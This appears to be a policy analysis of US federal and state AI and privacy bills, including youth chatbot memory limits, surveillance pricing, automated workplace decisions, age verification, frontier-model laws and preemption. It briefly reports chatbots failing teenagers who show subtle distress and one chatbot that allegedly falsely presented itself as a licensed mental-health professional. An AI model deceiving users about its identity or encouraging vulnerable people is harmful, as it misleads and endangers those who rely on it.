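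The most unusual provision of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026) would let a chatbot draw only on what a minor had told it in the current session. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first, though a parent could extend it to at most 30 days. Companies would also have to remind minors that they are not talking to a person, and turn off notifications, rewards for frequent use, unprompted messages and typing bubbles for them.

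The committee adopted four more amendments, so some of these details may have changed. During the debate, Cruz argued that parents should be able to allow a longer memory for uses such as learning a language. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee also removed the private right of action, which would have let parents sue, but EPIC still supported the bill.

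EFF and EPIC agree on much of this. Writing for EFF in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, Daly (2026) welcomes the limits on training and profiling but says Congress must set them for everyone. She argues that if the limits protect only minors, services will check everyone's age.

The substitute says that nothing in it requires an age gate or the collection of new data about age. Its duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances would have made this clear to a reasonable person. EFF's argument is about incentives. Suppose a user mentions a tenth-grade chemistry test and a curfew. The company could treat her as a minor, but if it did this whenever it was in doubt, it would lose training data and advertising revenue from many adults, so checking ages might be more profitable.

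Some critics of the bill fear the opposite, that companies will claim not to know who is a minor. Both fears can't be right about the same company, because a company that can safely claim ignorance has no reason to check ages. OpenAI's existing system suggests a result between the two. According to ITIF, ChatGPT estimates users' ages from signals such as how old an account is and when the person is active. Adults mistaken for minors must take a selfie to get the adult version. Most users never have to prove their age under this system, but the company analyzes everyone's behavior to guess it.

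EFF's other privacy objection is overstated. The bill would let companies use minors' data to test for and address "harm to users", and Daly says this means services will need to collect more of it. The bill permits this use but doesn't require companies to collect any data. She is right that the wording is vague, and a company could describe much of its ordinary training as safety work.

The two groups also disagree about regulating design. EFF argues that banning notifications interferes with teenagers' right to receive speech and with a service's right to decide how to present it. EPIC treats chatbots as products, and in a July 2026 press release it compares a harmful one to a car with faulty airbags. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the companion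 chatbot company Character.AI.

Typing bubbles seem closer to EPIC's view, since hiding them removes no ideas from the conversation. The memory limit is harder to classify because it regulates data but also changes what the chatbot says, since the chatbot can no longer draw on last week's conversation in its answers. A company could cite *Sorrell* against the limit. EFF's distinction between regulating data and regulating speech is therefore less clear for chatbots than for data brokers.

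### When the harm is in what the chatbot says

The Florida case began with the death of a 14-year-old boy, whose mother blamed his conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. It is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any one death, but parents and legislators are worried mainly about what chatbots say to children.

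A data rule may do nothing about a chatbot's harmful answers. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that she wants to die. Under strict data minimization, the company could still process her message to answer it. The answer could encourage her even if the company then deleted the chat, showed her no ads and trained nothing on her words. Straight Arrow cites an investigation by Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine in which chatbots handled direct statements such as "I want to die" but consistently failed when distress was subtler or emerged over time.

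Data rules might help in two indirect ways, though no one has measured either effect. According to the findings in Markey's bill, safeguards weaken in long conversations, and a limit on memory would at least break up an attachment that develops over months. The Office of Senator Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager* also argues that data limits would change companies' financial incentives to train chatbots that encourage extreme emotional attachment. That is plausible, but a company could still earn subscription fees from attached users. It could also train on adults' chats, and the same model might then talk to teenagers. EFF's version would weaken the incentive more because it would cover adults too.

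EFF accepts that some chatbots have had troubling interactions with vulnerable people. It calls for "targeted enforcement against bad actors" and privacy laws for everyone, but doesn't specify which laws prosecutors should enforce. One example of enforcement is Pennsylvania's May 2026 lawsuit against Character.AI, which alleges that a chatbot falsely presented itself as a licensed mental-health professional. Families can also sue over defective products or negligence. But these cases usually come after someone has been hurt. They would also become harder to win if courts accepted a broad version of EFF's view that regulating a chatbot's design means regulating speech.

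EPIC has proposed a broader alternative, the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text written with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. It became the basis of a House bill in July 2026. EPIC says the House version would require adults' opt-in consent for training on their chats and ban such training for minors. It would also let all users see and delete their records, and let individuals sue. This meets much of EFF's demand for protection at every age, but companies would still have some reason to check ages because they would have to switch off some features for minors. The bill also addresses harmful conversations more directly than a pure data law, by requiring monthly assessments of risks such as emotional dependence. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm, which is EFF's original complaint about KOSA.

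ITIF agrees with EFF in opposing universal age checks and content restrictions, but it also opposes bans on targeted advertising because it says the ads pay for free services. It proposes that parents set a "child flag" on a device that apps could read without asking anyone for ID. The flag would answer much of EFF's objection to rules for minors, but it would cover only children whose parents turned it on.

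ITIF also supports crisis protocols like the one in California's law on companion chatbots, which requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Companies can do this without an age gate. The requirement is still a rule about what a chatbot says, but it is much narrower than a general duty to prevent harm, and it applies when the teenager in the example needs help.

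## How do Tsukayama and EFF apply the argument to state AI bills?

California's chatbot law is one of dozens of AI laws that states have passed, while Congress has passed very few. Hayley Tsukayama works on state legislation at EFF. She discussed state AI bills at length in Lima-Strong's *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (2025), a July interview on the news site Tech Policy Press.

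Tsukayama wants rules for both government and private uses of AI. She said so after the other guest, Scott Babwah Brennen, described how a Texas legislator had narrowed a broad bill on discriminatory algorithms to one mainly about government use. She also argued that a government agency buying an automated decision system is in effect making rules. A new printer doesn't change who gets benefits, but software that flags some claims for extra review might, and the public may have had no say in how it picks them. She wants agencies to report when they use such systems, think about how they collect the data that goes into them, and make sure the results are equitable.

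Tsukayama was warier of laws requiring labels on AI-generated material, because labels might discourage lawful expression, and she had similar concerns about many child-safety bills. Drawing on her years of work on privacy, she also warned that companies had backed privacy bills that sounded good but contained definitions and exemptions that left business practices mostly unchanged. She expected them to try the same with AI. Virginia's privacy law, which began as a draft from an Amazon lobbyist, is an example.

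In the interview, Tsukayama does not mention "Privacy First" or say that a privacy law should come before AI laws. Her colleague Adam Schwartz has explicitly linked "Privacy First" to a bill on surveillance pricing. For the other bills discussed here, the link is an inference from EFF's positions.

### Bills about data

In its review of California's 2025 session, EFF (2025) counted A.B. 566 as a win. EPIC explains that the law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires browsers to let people use a single signal to tell every site they visit not to sell or share their data. This makes opting out much easier, but EFF's model law would instead require opt-in consent.

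In 2025, EFF spent much of its effort defending an older law, California's wiretapping statute. The statute lets people sue over intercepted communications, and some have used it against websites that track visitors. S.B. 690 would have exempted tracking for "any business purpose". EFF called the bill the Corporate Coverup Act and, with its allies, stopped it.

The bill came back in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session, individuals can no longer sue websites and apps under the statute's rules on devices that record whom a person communicates with. Only the state attorney general can enforce those rules online. People can still sue over wiretapping and eavesdropping, the claims lawyers commonly bring over cookies and chat tools. But the new limit applies to some pending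 cases and weakens the private right of action that EFF considers essential.

Newsom vetoed A.B. 1542, which was closer to EFF's model. It would have barred businesses from selling or sharing sensitive data, including precise location. According to Wiley Rein's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), the bill made an exception for people who intentionally directed the disclosure.

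Surveillance pricing means charging people different prices for the same product based on their personal data. For example, a shop might work out from a customer's browsing that she has just had a baby and charge her more for a thermometer. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, reported on six companies that supply surveillance pricing services to hundreds of businesses, including grocery stores. Schwartz's June 2026 post for EFF lists cases that researchers have found. In one, The Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in some zip codes, and Asian customers were twice as likely as others to be offered the higher price.

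A.B. 2564 would have banned surveillance pricing by retailers in California and let customers sue for a court order and attorney fees. It would still have allowed price differences that reflected only the cost of serving different customers, and publicly posted discounts for groups such as seniors or loyalty-program members. Schwartz calls the bill "a specific application" of data minimization and of the ban on pay-for-privacy. People who open a shopping app do not expect a record of their clicks to determine what they pay later. Schwartz concedes that surveillance pricing sometimes lowers prices, as its defenders say, but objects to making people give up their privacy for a discount.

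Schwartz gives two reasons why this bill would be needed even if a strong privacy law already required minimization. First, many existing laws exempt data that a company collects from its own customers, though EFF's model law does not. Second, customers and regulators usually can't tell which data produced a price, so they would struggle to enforce a general rule. This second problem would remain under EFF's model law, so Schwartz's argument implies that one strong privacy law would not be enough, at least for this harm.

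An earlier bill, A.B. 446, had failed. A.B. 2564 passed the Senate 22 to 14, but the Assembly never took the final vote on the Senate's version. In *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*, Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, blames "fear mongering" about its effects on small businesses.

### Bills about decisions

EFF has gone further beyond privacy law in supporting limits on automated decisions at work. S.B. 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" of 2025, would have required employers to tell applicants and workers when they used an automated decision system. Employers could not have fired or disciplined anyone based solely on the system's output. If they relied mainly on the output, a person would first have had to review it along with other information. EFF called the bill "a great start" and wanted similar protections against automated decisions by landlords, insurers and immigration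 authorities.

The bill would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input when disciplining or firing a worker. Suppose a delivery company fires a driver because his average rating fell below 4.6. Data minimization would probably let the company keep the ratings, since it needs to know how its deliveries are going, but S.B. 7 would have prohibited the firing.

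Newsom vetoed S.B. 7 in October 2025. He said he shared the sponsor's concerns but found the rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). EFF attributed the veto to objections from companies including Uber and Lyft.

Newsom signed a successor, S.B. 947, on 30 September 2026 despite opposition from the state's chamber of commerce. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone, and workers can request the data used in such a decision. Newsom also signed A.B. 1883, which restricts workplace tools that collect neural data or try to recognize people's emotions. EFF counts both laws as victories in Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026).

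S.B. 947 has two weaknesses by EFF's standards. Its main safeguard is human review, which EFF considers inadequate for decisions about arrests or government benefits. Workers also may not be able to enforce the bill themselves. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that only one of the session's notable AI and privacy bills, on children's companion chatbots, created a new private right of action.

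EFF also supported S.B. 524, a 2025 law that requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report. A privacy law would do little here, because the danger is that a court might mistake an AI-generated account of an arrest for the officer's own memory.

Colorado's broader 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. EFF called the act "a solid foundation", partly because its risk assessments would make companies look for problems before anyone complained. EFF also wanted Colorado to add a private right of action.

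The act never took effect. Tsukayama noted in the 2025 interview that legislators in other states were waiting to see whether Colorado would keep it. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, S.B. 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it. The new law requires disclosures and gives people certain rights when software materially influences an important decision about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In the earlier postcode example, a rejected applicant from group B might learn that software had helped reject her, but this law would not oblige the employer to prevent the gap between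 the groups, so she would have to rely on civil rights law for that.

### Bills about access

EFF has opposed California's age verification bills for years because they lead services to demand sensitive data from everyone. The most important of these bills in 2026 was A.B. 1709, one version of which would have banned people under 16 from social media. EFF warned that this version would end online anonymity. It said a similar ban in Australia had locked out some adults and increased the use of virtual private networks.

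The final text is narrower. It forbids platforms to offer "addictive" features, such as autoplay and certain feeds, to users under 16, and requires reasonable measures to keep those features from them. In a letter of 31 August, EFF (2026) still asked for a veto, saying the bill functioned as a social media ban for under-16s. That seems overstated, because by the law firms' account a 15-year-old could still use a platform with those features turned off. EFF's privacy objection is stronger, because the bill gives platforms a reason to check everyone's age. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September.

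He signed S.B. 1119, the bill on children's companion chatbots, on the same day. It lets companies either estimate users' ages or apply the child protections by default. Under the second option, adults would not face an age gate, but they would have to accept a chatbot designed to be safe for children.

### Bills about models

A.B. 412 would require AI developers to track the copyrighted works they train on and answer questions from the owners. EFF has argued that small developers could not manage this and that the bill would leave the market to the largest companies. It still opposed the bill in its *A.B. 412 Opposition Letter June 2026* (2026). The bill is not in Wiley Rein's list of the main AI measures that legislators passed that session.

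EFF has had less to say about frontier-model laws, which place duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California's first major attempt, S.B. 1047, would have required safety testing, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report risks, and strengthens protections for employees who raise concerns, according to HR Brew (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. EFF's review of the 2025 session does not mention S.B. 53. Tsukayama took no side when Lima-Strong asked about such bills. She said states try ambitious bills, learn where the opposition lies, and adjust. Babwah Brennen had just given an example: New York's sponsors left out some of S.B. 1047's least popular provisions, and California then borrowed from New York for S.B. 53.

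Tsukayama came closer to a position in September 2026, when Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI and a possible "kill switch". In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, which she co-wrote, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed the order as a chance for public discussion. But they said the most immediate concerns were harms already occurring, such as biased automated decisions in employment, rather than "sci-fi scenarios" about rogue superintelligence.

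This argument is about priorities and does not by itself show that frontier-model laws are a mistake. The case for such laws does not depend on a rogue superintelligence, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous in the hands of an ordinary criminal. The developer usually learns about such abilities first, from its own tests. If it keeps the results private, legislators and potential victims cannot prepare, and lawsuits after a major attack may come too late. The Governor of California (2024), promising to keep working on the issue after the S.B. 1047 veto, also spoke of a duty to protect people from "potentially catastrophic risks".

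EFF's 2023 objections to licensing AI developers have less force against these laws. S.B. 53 does not require a license, and its main duties fall on large companies. It relies on disclosure, which EFF supports when employers use automated decision systems. A more serious objection is that disclosure may not achieve much, since a company can publish a vague safety plan and still comply.

EFF might reasonably worry that a focus on catastrophic risks will crowd out other concerns. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed S.B. 53 and vetoed S.B. 7 two weeks later. But in 2026 he signed both S.B. 947 and S.B. 813, which sets up a system for independent organizations to assess the risks of AI models. California evidently could pass both kinds of law in one session.

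### Building on a privacy law in Washington State

EFF has backed more kinds of rules than "Privacy First" alone would suggest, including AI-specific rules on firing and police reports and a separate ban on surveillance pricing. The kind of conduct a bill regulates seems to matter most. EFF tends to support limits on what companies and governments do to people with data or software, and to oppose limits on what people may read, say or build. Its July 2023 advice to regulate harmful uses rather than the technology predicts these positions better than the white paper does.

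The two approaches can also work together, since a privacy law can be the foundation for rules on decisions. Washington State has part of that foundation in its My Health My Data Act of 2023. The act bars companies from collecting or sharing a person's health data without opt-in consent unless they need the data to provide something the person requested. It also lets people see and delete their data, and those harmed in their business or property can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

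EFF argues that the same structure could protect all kinds of data. It says privacy laws can require consent, minimization, both, or whichever of the two a company chooses, and that it has supported all four versions at different times. This accounts for some of the ambiguity about consent in its model law. Washington lets companies choose, which EFF considers the weakest version because they will pick whichever is more profitable.

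EFF's discussion of the act does not mention automated decisions, so treating the act as a base for AI rules is an inference. Washington's HB 1671 shows how this could work. According to JD Supra's *Washington State's 2026 Tech Legislative Agenda*, the bill combined general privacy rights with a right to contest certain automated decisions, and it prohibited discriminatory data processing. For example, a landlord's software might reject a tenant after inferring from her pharmacy purchases that she is ill. The privacy rules would limit the landlord's access to the purchase data, and the decision rules would let her challenge the rejection even if the landlord had obtained the data lawfully.

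The existing health act does not cover data about people as employees, so a rule like S.B. 947 would need a broader privacy law, which Washington has not passed yet. A general privacy bill that would have added a section to the health act's chapter of state law died in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Legislators also considered a separate bill on AI in major decisions. EPIC's *Washington state lawmakers to consider controversial automated decision-making bill* (2026) quotes an EPIC lawyer who stressed that the bill would affect only a small fraction of AI uses.

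### Preemption

Congress can override all these state laws. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. EFF opposed it, saying that many of its arguments against preempting state privacy laws also applied to AI. EFF argued that states respond faster than Congress, and that a ban would stop them from acting even if Congress did nothing for the decade. The Senate removed the ban in July.

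Tsukayama said in the interview that she did not expect a federal law to replace the state ones soon. When she was a reporter in 2010, people were telling her that this would be the year for a federal privacy law. She also thought that overriding state laws and replacing them with "nothing" would again be unpopular. A few months later, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill. EFF wrote to Congress that this would favor "a few, deep-pocketed companies", and said its concerns applied equally to a standalone bill or an executive order. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reports that California officials reacted angrily.

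EFF's position conflicts with some of its own aims. EFF often objects to AI rules because they burden small developers, but a small developer may find fifty sets of rules harder to follow than one. Keeping Congress from overriding state laws also protects laws that EFF opposes, such as A.B. 1709. EFF evidently prefers to fight those laws one at a time rather than lose the state laws it supports as well.

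In September 2026, leading AI executives endorsed a White House plan that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer. Each would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has not passed any of them.
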